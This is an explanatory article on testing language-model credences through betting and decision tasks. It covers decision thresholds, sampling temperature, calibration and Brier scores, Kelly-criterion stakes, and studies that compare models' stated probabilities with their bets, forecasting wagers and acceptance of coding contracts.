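# Betting and Choice Behavior as Tests of Language Model Credences

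## Degrees of belief and how choices can reveal them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone who expects rain tomorrow may have a credence of 0.7 in rain. When asked how likely rain is, a large language model may answer "70%", and researchers often treat such a number as the model's degree of confidence. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers mean this literally, and that the evidence that models have credences at all is inconclusive.

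A betting test uses a model's choices as evidence of what it believes. An experimenter offers the model a bet on rain, lets it skip a question that carries a penalty for wrong answers, or charges it for a hint, and then checks whether the choice fits the model's stated 70%. If the choices fit the stated numbers over many such offers, that is a reason to credit the model with a functional credence, meaning a state that counts as a credence because, together with preferences, it guides both reports and choices. This definition doesn't require neurons or a feeling of being sure.

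### Prices, odds and belief

The idea that bets reveal degrees of belief is about a hundred years old. In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote of probability as a "measurement of belief qua basis of action". The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used betting to define degree of belief. In the modern wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, your degree of belief in an event is p if p is the price at which you would buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

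The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a bet that pays £1 if it rains at noon tomorrow. For someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain, the bet is worth 70p on average. That person should be glad to buy it for 60p or sell it for 80p, and indifferent at 70p. The price can also be stated as odds. Buying at 70p means risking 70p to win 30p, which is odds of 7 to 3, and those odds correspond to a credence of 7/(7+3), or 0.7.

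Money causes trouble here. A pound matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so two people may pay different prices for the bet while agreeing exactly about the weather. De Finetti suggested keeping the prizes small, but people may not bother about trifles, as Ramsey had pointed out. Ramsey's own method starts from preferences alone. He first worked out utilities, which are numbers for how much an agent values each outcome, by using a proposition that the agent treats like a fair coin toss and does not otherwise care about. He then looked for a gamble that the agent finds exactly as good as a sure thing. If the agent is indifferent between getting A for certain and a gamble that yields B if X is true and C if X is false, the agent's credence in X is

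$$P(X) = \frac{u(A) - u(C)}{u(B) - u(C)}$$

With utilities of 10 for B, 0 for C and 6 for A, the credence comes out at 0.6.

In 1954 the American statistician Leonard Savage proved a general version. If an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions (for instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C), exactly one set of probabilities fits them, along with a set of utilities that is fixed except for its zero point and unit. Someone who knew all of the agent's preferences could therefore recover both its beliefs and its values. An experimenter who sees only a handful of choices may be unable to separate the two, since a refused bet may reflect a low credence or a strong dislike of losing. Philosophers dispute whether bets can *define* credence, but the experiments need only the weaker claim that credences have detectable effects on choices.

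### The decision threshold

To get from a credence to a predicted choice, one needs a rule for choosing. The usual one is expected utility. The expected utility of an option *a* is

$$EU(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

where *s* runs over the ways things might turn out, p(s) is the agent's credence in each, and u(a,s) is the utility of having chosen *a* in that case. The rule, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, is to "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

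Many tests of a model's credences come down to a choice between acting and declining. Say that acting brings a gain g if the proposition is true and a loss l if it is false, while declining brings nothing. For an agent with credence p, acting has an expected utility of pg − (1−p)l. That is above zero when pg > (1−p)l, and moving the terms in p to one side gives

$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. Here it is for three offers, with the choice an agent should make at a credence of 0.7:

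| Offer | Threshold | Expected utility of acting at 0.7 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet that gains 2 or loses 1 | 1/(2+1) = 1/3 | 1.4 − 0.3 = +1.1 | Accept |
| Question worth 1 point if right, minus 9 if wrong | 9/(1+9) = 0.9 | 0.7 − 2.7 = −2.0 | Skip |
| Bet at even stakes, gaining 1 or losing 1 | 1/(1+1) = 0.5 | 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 | Accept |

An agent with credence 0.7 in its answer should skip the question with the heavy penalty, even though the answer is more likely right than wrong. The threshold for answering each question depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, so multiplying both by 100 doesn't change it. If declining has a nonzero payoff, the gain and loss must be measured relative to that payoff.

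Accepting a single bet that gains 2 or loses 1 shows only that the agent's credence is above 1/3. Experimenters can narrow the range by offering bets with different thresholds. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, offered models bets that gained 2, 4, 9 or 19 points or lost 1, with thresholds of 33.3%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A model that accepts the bet when it gains 4 but refuses it when it gains 2 behaves as if its credence is between 20% and 33.3%.

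Smolin and Wilder also posed each of these decisions in two other ways, as an instruction to act above a given probability and as a rule that a missed case is so many times worse than a false alarm. All three wordings describe the same decision for an agent that cares only about its expected score. As an example of a mismatch, they describe a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then turns down a bet on it at 2 to 1. At 60%, that bet has an expected value of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 points. They found that weaker models shift their thresholds with the wording, often requiring a higher probability when the decision is framed as a bet, and that the strongest models they tested mostly do not. They leave open whether requiring a higher probability for bets is an error or an aversion to risk.

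### How a language model produces a choice

A language model makes a choice by producing text, and how it produces that text affects what an experimenter can infer from the choice. The model receives a prompt split into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program then randomly picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In Keeling and Street's example, the prompt "Who directed Fight Club?" may yield "David", and the longer text then yields "Fincher". When the prompt describes a bet, the next token may be "accept" or "decline".

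The user can adjust the lottery. The commonest setting is the temperature T, which enters where the model's raw scores x for the tokens become probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

A model that gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 and "decline" 0.3 at a temperature of 1 will accept in 70% of many runs. The same model accepts 84% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, 60% at 2, and always at temperatures close to 0. Its parameters, and so whatever it has learned, are the same at every temperature. Excluding unlikely tokens from sampling distorts the frequencies in a similar way. Keeling and Street suggest a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded as the least arbitrary choice, because it reproduces the probabilities that the model learned in training.

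How often a model accepts a bet is different from its credence. An agent that maximises expected utility and has a credence of 0.7 in a claim will always accept a bet that gains 2 if the claim is true and loses 1 if it is false, because 0.7 is above the break-even credence of 1/3. Accepting the bet on only 70% of runs would be a sign of noise. In Smolin and Wilder's data, belief and choice are weakly and noisily related in the weaker models, while the stronger models come closer to switching cleanly from declining to accepting at a threshold.

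Current models complicate matters further by writing out reasoning before they answer. The probability of an answer y to a prompt x is then an average over all the reasoning texts z that the model might have written, as in this formula from *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025):

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(y \mid x,z)\,\pi(z \mid x)$$

Suppose a model's written reasoning favours a bet in half of its runs and opposes it in the other half, and the probability of "accept" after the reasoning is 0.98 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The model accepts in half of all runs, but the probability of "accept" at the end of a single run is never near 0.5. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) describes this effect in models that handle both images and text, where a high probability for the answer after written reasoning reflects commitment to the reasoning more than a good chance of being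 correct.

The reasoning a model writes before stating a probability can affect the answer enough to spoil a comparison with its bets. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with which piece of reasoning came first. An experimenter who asks for a probability in one run and offers the bet in another may therefore find a mismatch that comes from differences in the reasoning, even if the model was consistent within each run.

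### Three numbers to set beside the choice

The *stated probability* is the number a model writes when asked how likely something is. The *token probability* is the probability the model's output distribution gives to an answer token, such as "True" after the prompt "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?". *Answer frequency* is the share of repeated samples that give the same answer. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the most common answer appears in 6 of 10 samples, so its frequency is 0.6.

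Keeling and Street doubt that a model's stated probability, answer frequency or token probability can simply be equated with a credence. The stated probability is sampled like all other text, so a second run may produce a different number. Answer frequency depends on the temperature. Token probabilities are assigned to words rather than to the propositions that credences are about. "Yes", "sure" and "absolutely" all affirm that Fincher directed the film, so their probabilities ought to be added up, but there is no obvious way to count the probability that the model gives to "probably".

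In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held each model's answer fixed and changed only the text in front of it, across five open models and four sets of questions. The average token probability of the answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had asked the model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was right. At even stakes, a bettor who treated these figures as the probability that an answer was right would refuse a bet on it at 0.149 and take the bet at 0.732.

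The readouts can also disagree with each other. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 with a second confidence measure, although each helped predict when the models declined to answer. Researchers therefore have to specify in advance which measure they are comparing with the choice.

### Calibration and the Brier score

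Most published work on these numbers instead tests whether they match the facts. A forecaster is calibrated if 70% of the things it calls 70% likely are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the simplest example of perfect calibration, a model that always states a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, so a single forecast can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. Developers seldom publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in nine recent model reports, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

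The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast p and the outcome y, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Over N forecasts one takes the average:

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.09 (0.3 squared) if it rains and 0.49 (0.7 squared) if it stays dry. If the forecast is 0.7 on each of 100 days and 70 of them are wet, the average score is 0.21. A forecaster who gave 1 on each wet day and 0 on each dry day would score 0. Both forecasters are calibrated, but only the second distinguishes wet days from dry ones. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their actual credence.

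Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that one model can get a better score than another merely by making fewer mistakes. If two models claim certainty on every question and one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their Brier scores are 0.10 and 0.40, although they express confidence in the same way.

Calibration and the Brier score don't take choices into account, so a model can do well on them and badly in a betting test. Suppose a model forecasts rain at 0.7 on each of 100 days, and it rains on 70 of them. Each day the model can take a bet that gains 2 points if it rains and loses 1 if it doesn't, and each day it refuses. By its own forecasts, it gives up an expected 1.1 points a day. Its calibration is perfect, but either the 0.7 has no influence on its betting or something else, such as a dislike of bets, outweighs it.

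Suppose another model forecasts rain at 0.9 on 100 days, of which only 60 turn out wet. Its Brier score is 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. But it accepts every bet that gains 1 or loses 4 (threshold 0.8) and refuses every bet that gains 1 or loses 19 (threshold 0.95), which are the right choices for an agent whose credence is 0.9. On the bets it accepts, it wins 60 points and loses 160.

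## Deciding beforehand what a match or a mismatch would show

Suppose a model forecasts a 70% chance of rain and then refuses a 2-to-1 bet on it. An experimenter who thinks models have credences can attribute the refusal to a dislike of losing, while a sceptical colleague will say the 70% was only text. If the model had accepted, the experimenter would have claimed a success and the colleague would have attributed the choice to arithmetic. Neither result would count against either view. For the test to count, they have to agree beforehand which explanations each result would leave open and which controls would exclude them.

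### From choices to credences

The argument that a betting test is meant to support has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A functional credence guides an agent's choices, together with its preferences.
2. This model's choices follow its stated probability across varied tasks.
3. Therefore the stated probability reports a functional credence.

The conclusion doesn't follow logically. Fire makes smoke, but smoke in a theatre can come from a machine. The argument works only as an inference to the best explanation, which needs the further premise that nothing else explains the match as well.

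Keeling and Street reason in the same way about whether models have credences at all. Their example is a model that moves around a simulated space with commands such as "move left" and then describes the layout. Degrees of confidence about the space would explain this ability, but statistical patterns in language might explain it too. They set aside models' reports of their own confidence, because models learn to mimic human language and could produce "I'm 75% sure" without being in any such state. Choices are a second source of evidence, but a model also makes its choices in text, and a good enough imitation of someone who is 70% sure of rain would include that person's bets.

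A model's bets can match its stated probabilities without depending on them. If a model calls an event 70% likely, all four bets in Smolin and Wilder's experiment are worth taking, since even the least favorable is worth taking above 33.3%. A model that accepts every bet would therefore look perfectly consistent. Adding a bet that gains 1 or loses 4, which is worth taking only above 80%, gives the test a bet that a consistent model would refuse. The events also have to vary in probability, so that a consistent model accepts some bets and refuses others at the same odds.

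Smolin and Wilder tested models on varied tasks, collecting sixteen outputs on each of 500 cases in three unrelated fields. The models decided whether to test patients for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. Smolin and Wilder then predicted each model's decisions from its probability judgements, and the judgements from the decisions. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence for the second premise, at least for those models.

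### If the choices match

A match may show only that the model can do arithmetic with a number it wrote earlier. If the bet comes after the forecast in the same conversation, the text already contains "70%", and the model can work out that 0.7 is more than 1/3 without any view about the weather. An experimenter can check for this by changing the 70% in the transcript to 20% before offering the bet. If the model now declines, although the evidence about the weather is the same, its choice depends on the written number.

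The standard precaution is to ask for the probability and offer the bet in separate contexts, so that the model can't see one answer when it gives the other. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this in tests of medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026). A model may still write a fresh probability while it reasons about the bet, but that doesn't rule out a credence, since a person who works out a bet on paper has one too. If the model arrives at about 70% for Monday in both contexts and about 40% for Tuesday in both, something other than the earlier text is producing those numbers, and the numbers are guiding its choices.

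A developer may also have trained the model to look consistent, for instance on examples that pair high stated probabilities with accepted bets. To control for this, researchers can pose decisions unlike the ones in training. Smolin and Wilder did something similar. They fitted their statistical model to two wordings of a decision and used it to predict choices under a third. They also fitted it to two fields and predicted choices in the remaining one. The predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models and got much worse for weaker ones. However, the third wording was new only to the statistical model. The language models may have been trained on bets already, and outsiders seldom know what the training data contained.

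It's also debatable how damaging this explanation is. If training made the stated number guide choices in every new situation, training gave the model a functional credence, because a functional credence is defined by what it does, not by where it came from. The experimenter only needs to rule out a narrow habit of letting the stated number guide choices in bets and a few other familiar formats.

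Using separate contexts does not remove the effect of a surface cue that appears in both prompts. A model might give a high probability and accept the bet whenever a question mentions a famous director, whatever the question asks about him. To detect this, the experimenter can reword the question without changing its meaning. Keeling and Street note that models give different token probabilities after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". If the probabilities and the choices shift together under such rewordings, the match is partly due to the wording. The experimenter can also offer the opposite bet. At a credence of 0.7 in rain, a bet that gains 2 points if it stays dry and loses 1 if it rains is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 points. A consistent model therefore accepts the bet on rain and refuses this one, while a model that is only responding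 to a familiar phrase will accept both.

### If they don't match

Now take the model that states 70% and, in a separate context, refuses the 2-to-1 bet on rain. There are at least four explanations that leave its credence intact, and each has its own control:

| Explanation of the refusal | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown utility, such as a strong dislike of losing | Supply the probability ("the chance of rain is exactly 70%") and vary the stakes | The model still refuses at 2 to 1 but accepts at some better odds |
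| Failed arithmetic | Replace the bet with an instruction to act if rain is more than 1/3 likely | The model acts on the instruction but chooses erratically among bets |
| A belief that changed between prompts | Ask for the probability again in runs that also describe the bet | The stated probability drops below 1/3 |
| A trained habit of refusing bets | Offer a bet that cannot lose | The model refuses that too |

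Supplied probabilities are especially useful because they remove the model's own belief as a factor in the choice. If the model accepts a bet at a supplied 70% but refuses the same bet at its own stated 70%, a dislike of losing, bad arithmetic and a blanket refusal to gamble are unlikely to explain the difference, since each should have affected both choices. Either the model's belief changed between prompts or its choice wasn't based on the probability it stated.

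Even the latter finding would not show that the model lacks credences. Yamin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning may lead a model to state distorted probabilities while some other quantity governs its decisions. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the wording shifted the weaker models' thresholds, but each model's choices under all the wordings still rose and fell together from case to case. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models have degrees of belief but don't hold them directly as probabilities. A mismatch is therefore evidence first against the model's stated probabilities, and it becomes evidence against the model having credences when its choices are also inconsistent with each other.

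A changed belief is harder to exclude. Using separate contexts prevents copying, but it makes a changed belief more likely because the model may reason differently each time. The offer of a bet can also change what the model believes. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, argue that a person's degree of belief in a proposition can differ from her degree of belief that it would be true if she bet on it. For example, a stranger who offers generous odds on rain may know something about the weather. Similarly, a model may treat a prompt that contains a bet as a trick question.

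As a reasonable compromise, Smolin and Wilder used their experiment with repeated reasoning to get a probability and a decision from separate runs that continued the same reasoning. The two answers generally predicted each other better, sometimes much better, when they came from the same reasoning. An experimenter who finds a mismatch across unrelated runs should check whether it persists when the runs share their reasoning before drawing any conclusion.

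Not knowing an agent's utilities also causes problems outside the laboratory. In an example from Yamin and colleagues, a medical agent asks a patient too few follow-up questions. It may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may be treating questions as a burden on the patient, and its developer would need to fix each problem differently. Measuring how far risk aversion can shift the betting threshold requires separate experiments.

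### Credences without preferences

The extreme case of unknown utility is a model with no preferences at all. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think it is unclear whether language models have any, and they reject bets as a way to measure a model's beliefs. An experimenter can promise to pay a model a dollar if it rains, or to pay it according to its Brier score, but the model can't receive the money and might not care about it if it could.

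Philosophers had already run into this problem with people. In *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), Eriksson and Hájek imagine a Zen monk who believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but is indifferent among all things. He has degrees of belief, but no bet attracts or repels him. They argue that if such a monk is conceivable, no account that ties degrees of belief to preferences by definition can be right. They prefer to treat degree of belief as a basic concept rather than define it through betting.

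Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, accepts part of this. If an agent gives winning and losing the same utility u, a bet is worth pu + (1−p)u = u at every credence p, so two monks with different beliefs would have identical preferences. Assuming that everyone prefers some outcomes to others wouldn't solve the problem, because ordinary preferences can also fit more than one set of beliefs. Elliott proposes asking what the monks would prefer if their beliefs stayed the same but their desires changed. If both wanted money, the one more confident in the claim about Everest would pay more for a bet on it.

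Elliott illustrates the idea with a robot called Robo, whose head has one compartment for beliefs and another for desires. Many combinations of beliefs and desires produce the same behaviour. But if an observer holds the beliefs fixed and tries every setting of the desires, the resulting pattern of preferences fits only one set of beliefs. He offers this as an account of what degrees of belief are, and explicitly leaves aside how to measure them from observed choices.

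Still, an experimenter can use the idea as a control for language models by assigning the payoffs in the prompt instead of hoping that the model cares about dollars. Suppose a model puts a patient's chance of kidney disease at 20%. If the prompt makes a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for ordering a test is 1/3, and the model should not order it. If a missed case is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and the model should order it. To get both right, the model has to follow instructions, but it doesn't need to want anything for itself.

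This control depends on the belief staying the same when the payoffs change. Elliott could stipulate this for Robo, but a language model processes the payoffs and the medical facts together, so the experimenter should ask for the probability under each set of payoffs. The model must also respond to the payoffs. If its choices stay the same whatever the stakes, even when the probabilities are supplied, then its choices, like the monk's, are no evidence for or against a credence.

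The philosopher David Christensen has a different objection to relying on preferences. As Elliott reports it, degrees of belief do many things besides setting the price of bets. Someone may come off well at a party because she is confident that people will like her, and an athlete may perform badly because he expects to fail. Elliott agrees that these roles matter and proposes a toy scoring system, with weights of 3, 2 and 1 for three roles and a pass mark of 4. He thinks of the role worth 3 as the link to preferences, which a state needs in order to pass but which isn't enough by itself. For a language model, responding to evidence is an obvious further role. An experimenter could change one test result in a patient's record and check whether the model's stated probability and its decision move together.

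### How much a controlled match would prove

If a model's choices follow its stated probabilities under all of these controls, an interpretationist may conclude that it has those credences. Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, defines a system as having certain beliefs and desires when one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that the view doesn't require consciousness and that very simple creatures could qualify. On this view, an explanation such as "the model only computes the choice from a written number" counts against the credences only to the extent that the model's choices stop following its stated probabilities in other situations.

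However, Smolin and Wilder point out that a single hidden number could encode any behaviour if the rules connecting it to choices were flexible enough. They therefore allowed only rules under which a higher degree of belief in an event makes the corresponding choice more likely. Successful prediction is informative under that restriction, but they concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

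Some sceptics argue that a language model can't know or believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means by which a system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet they came to track the truth in some domains. This reply shows that language models may have beliefs, not that they do, and Herrmann and Levinstein are open to the possibility that they have none.

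They would look for beliefs inside the model. They count an internal representation as belief-like to the degree that it meets four requirements: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* restates these as requirements that the representation be true where one would expect the system to be right, fit together with the system's other representations, occur across different domains, and typically help to generate the output. The use requirement excludes a pattern of activity that separates true sentences from false ones but doesn't affect what the model writes. Yamin and colleagues describe their comparison of stated probabilities with decisions as a way to apply this requirement. But the comparison uses only the model's outputs, so it can't identify which internal state, if any, produced both answers.

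Keeling and Street set the strictest standard. They distinguish a credence in the behaviourist sense, which is a summary of an agent's consistent choices, from a credence in the mentalist sense, which is a real state that helps cause those choices. In their view, researchers literally attribute mentalist credences to models, because they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Betting tests provide the kind of evidence a behaviourist needs. To satisfy a mentalist, an experimenter would also have to intervene on the model's internal states to change its confidence, then check whether its choices change too.

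## Offering bets and comparing them with stated probabilities

In the most direct betting test, the experimenter asks a model for the probability of an event, offers it a bet on the same event in a fresh context, and measures how far its stake is from the best stake at the stated probability. The best stake also depends on how much the bettor minds losing, so the experimenter tells the model which utility function to maximise.

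### From a probability to a stake

Prediction markets are convenient for this test because their contracts work like de Finetti's bets, paying one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. For example, a bettor with 100 dollars and a credence p that the event will happen can buy Yes contracts at a price m or No contracts at 1 − m.

A bettor with linear utility values every extra dollar equally. At a price of m, one dollar buys 1/m Yes contracts, which return p/m dollars on average if the bettor's credence is p. With a credence of 0.70 and a price of 0.55, every dollar staked on Yes returns an average of 1.27 dollars, a gain of 27 cents. This gain is the same for each dollar, so the bettor should stake all 100 dollars on Yes. At any credence below 0.55, the bettor should stake all 100 on No.

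If utility is logarithmic, each doubling of the bettor's money adds the same amount of utility, and losing everything is infinitely bad. Staking a fraction f of the bankroll on Yes then has an expected utility of

$$EU(f) = p\,\ln\left(1-f+\frac{f}{m}\right) + (1-p)\,\ln(1-f)$$

If the event happens, the bettor keeps the unstaked 1 − f and collects f/m from the contracts. If it doesn't, only 1 − f is left. At the best stake, betting slightly more would add as much expected utility in the first case as it takes away in the second:

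$$\frac{p\,(1-m)/m}{1-f+f/m} = \frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Solving for f gives

$$f^* = \frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

Gamblers call this rule the Kelly criterion. At p = 0.70 and m = 0.55, the best stake is 0.15/0.45, or one third of the bankroll. The bettor ends up with about 127 dollars if the event happens and 67 if it doesn't. When p is below m, the same reasoning gives a stake of (m − p)/m on No. Here are the best bets at a price of 0.55 for several credences:

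| Credence | Linear utility | Logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 100 on No | 27.27 on No |
| 0.54 | 100 on No | 1.82 on No |
| 0.56 | 100 on Yes | 2.22 on Yes |
| 0.70 | 100 on Yes | 33.33 on Yes |
| 0.99 | 100 on Yes | 97.78 on Yes |

A bet made under logarithmic utility is much more informative than one made under linear utility, because the experimenter can solve the formula for the credence, p = m + f(1 − m). A stake of 20 dollars on Yes at 0.55 implies a credence of 0.64. Under linear utility, a stake of 100 dollars on Yes at the same price implies only that the credence is above 0.55. Both inferences depend on the model adopting the utility function it was given, and a bet that is too small may come from extra risk aversion rather than a lower credence.

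### Seven models and 366 forecasting questions

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, ran this test on GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and three smaller open models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They used 366 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Every question opened after the models' training data ended and drew at least 100 forecasters.

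The researchers measured each model's confidence by its stated probability and by a token probability, which they obtained by telling the model to reply only "T" or "F" and comparing the probabilities of the two letters. They then offered the bet in a separate prompt, which gave the Metaculus probability as the market price and told the model to form its own estimate and maximise either linear or logarithmic utility with a limited bankroll.

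Pal and colleagues first checked that the models could do the task by having them bet on a fair coin, with heads priced at 0.25 or 0.75. GPT-4o and both Gemini models made the best possible bet every time. The others made errors in how much they bet, but only Gemma backed the wrong side, once with its entire 100 dollars. The strongest models bet correctly even though one of the worked examples in the prompt for logarithmic utility was wrong. It recommended betting 13.30 dollars on No at a credence of 0.15 and a price of 0.25, but the formula gives 40 dollars.

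On the Metaculus questions the models did far worse. Pal and colleagues measured the distance between each bet and the best bet given the model's own confidence, on a scale from 0 to 200, where 200 means staking everything on the wrong side. They compared the results with two baselines, never betting and betting as if every event had a probability of 0.5. In the example with a credence of 0.70 and a price of 0.55, never betting is 33 dollars away from the best logarithmic bet. Betting as if the probability were 0.5 means staking 9 dollars on No, which is 42 dollars away. Under logarithmic utility, most models were further from their own best bets than either baseline was, whichever measure of confidence Pal and colleagues used.

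Errors in sizing can't explain all of this, because the models often chose the wrong side. No model chose the side implied by its confidence more than 79% of the time in any condition, and some, including the GPT models, chose the other side more often than not. Each model's choices were still consistent with each other, with a correlation of around 0.9 between the sides it chose under linear and logarithmic utility.

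Random choices would be right about half the time, so being wrong more often than that needs a systematic cause. One possible cause is that models bet on the outcome they consider likelier and ignore the price. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.70 and the price is 0.90, Yes is likelier but overpriced. The best logarithmic bet is 22 dollars on No, but a model that ignores the price will bet on Yes. The fair-coin test can't reveal this mistake because neither side is likelier. Using a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, with heads priced at 0.90, would reveal it. The mistake can't explain every wrong bet, however, because Pal and colleagues report that models often bet against predictions they had made with high confidence.

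### The price as evidence

The betting prompt also included the market price, while the prompts that asked for a probability contained only the question. A sensible forecaster who learns that a hundred other people put an event at 0.55 may well revise a private estimate of 0.70. If the forecaster settles on the average, 0.625, the best stake falls from a third of the bankroll to a sixth. Pal and colleagues would count the smaller bet as a departure from the model's belief, although it would be the right bet for the revised belief.

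They did warn the models that the market was inefficient and might not reflect the true odds, which gives a model some reason to ignore the price, though it could still learn something from a price it doubts.

Learning from the price explains small bets better than bets on the wrong side. A forecaster who moves from 0.70 toward a price of 0.55 still has a reason to buy Yes until the estimate reaches the price, and has a reason to bet on No only after moving past it. A model could move past the price if it reasons afresh, especially when its first estimate was close to the price. Under linear utility, a drift from 0.56 to 0.54 moves the best bet by 200 dollars, the largest possible change, while under logarithmic utility it moves the best bet by only 4 dollars. Results under logarithmic utility are therefore better evidence of a large mismatch, and bets on the wrong side are stronger evidence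 when the stated probability was far from the price.

The agreement between bets under the two utility functions doesn't establish that the bets reflect a view about the events either, because both prompts showed the same price. A model that always bet on Yes at low prices and on No at high ones would place the same bets under both functions without having any such view.

The experimenter could ask for the probability again in a prompt that shows the price, and use that figure to compute the best bet. The experimenter could also offer the same bet at several invented prices, each in its own context. A model with a settled credence of 0.70 should buy Yes at 0.40 and 0.55, and No when Yes is priced at 0.85. If the model revises its belief at each price, the probabilities it states alongside the prices will change too. Smolin and Wilder used bets with fixed payoffs in points, matched with equivalent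 wordings of the same decision. Such bets avoid the problem because the odds aren't presented as anyone's forecast. The problem would be worse in a live market, where the model would have good reason to revise its belief in response to real traders' prices.

Two further experiments by Pal and colleagues involved no price. In one, models answered 400 trivia questions and could use a search tool, described as reliably correct, if they were unsure. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong, and Pal and colleagues recorded whether it changed its answer. They tested whether models searched less and kept their answers more often as their confidence rose, without setting a particular threshold. A score of +1 means a perfectly ordered relationship, and 0 means no relationship. Most scores for search were positive but far from 1, and two combinations of model and confidence measure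 scored close to 0. When the user challenged their answers, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. Confidence and behaviour were therefore only loosely related even where models had no crowd forecast to learn from, though usually in the expected direction.

Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Across the four versions of the betting experiment, the rank correlation between calibration and consistency ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, but with seven models, values of that size can easily arise by chance. Over the three experiments, token probabilities were the worst calibrated confidence measure, yet they matched behaviour better than stated probabilities did. Answer frequency had the highest average consistency, but Pal and colleagues used it only in the challenge experiment and only for the open models.

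Pal and colleagues think two explanations probably both contribute: the confidence measures may not capture the belief that the models act on, and the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. The first explanation is compatible with functional credences, but their experiments can't separate it from the second. The results still count against using either of their confidence measures as a measure of whatever drives a model's bets.

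### Accepting work that might fail

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found a much closer match between stated probabilities and choices. They offered models contracts to solve Python programming tasks. A model that accepted a contract gained one dollar if its program worked and lost one dollar if it failed, while declining cost nothing. Accepting therefore paid off on average only if the chance of success was above 50%. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts. For each contract, it estimated its chance of success and decided whether to accept, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out.

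Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while accepting only those for tasks the model could solve would earn an average of 50 cents per contract offered. All the models overestimated their chances and kept doing so after repeated failures, but their decisions were approximately rational given those estimates. If a model estimates its chance of success at 80%, accepting has an expected value of 60 cents by that estimate, even if the true chance is 50% and the true expected value is zero. GPT-4.1 remained highly overconfident, and its profits stayed around zero.

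This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because Barkan and colleagues estimated each model's utility function from the same decisions they were testing. A model that accepts only contracts with an estimated chance of success above 70% counts as risk-averse rather than inconsistent. The analysis can show only that acceptance rises with the estimate in a way that some utility function would explain.

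By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the offers and its profits had risen, but its average estimate of success had fallen comparatively little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to high risk aversion. Another possible explanation is that failure taught the model to decline work without affecting its stated probabilities as much. An experiment with a single pair of payoffs can't distinguish these explanations. If a failure cost three dollars instead of one, a risk-neutral model's threshold for accepting would rise to 75%, and the experimenter could check whether the model's choices shifted accordingly.

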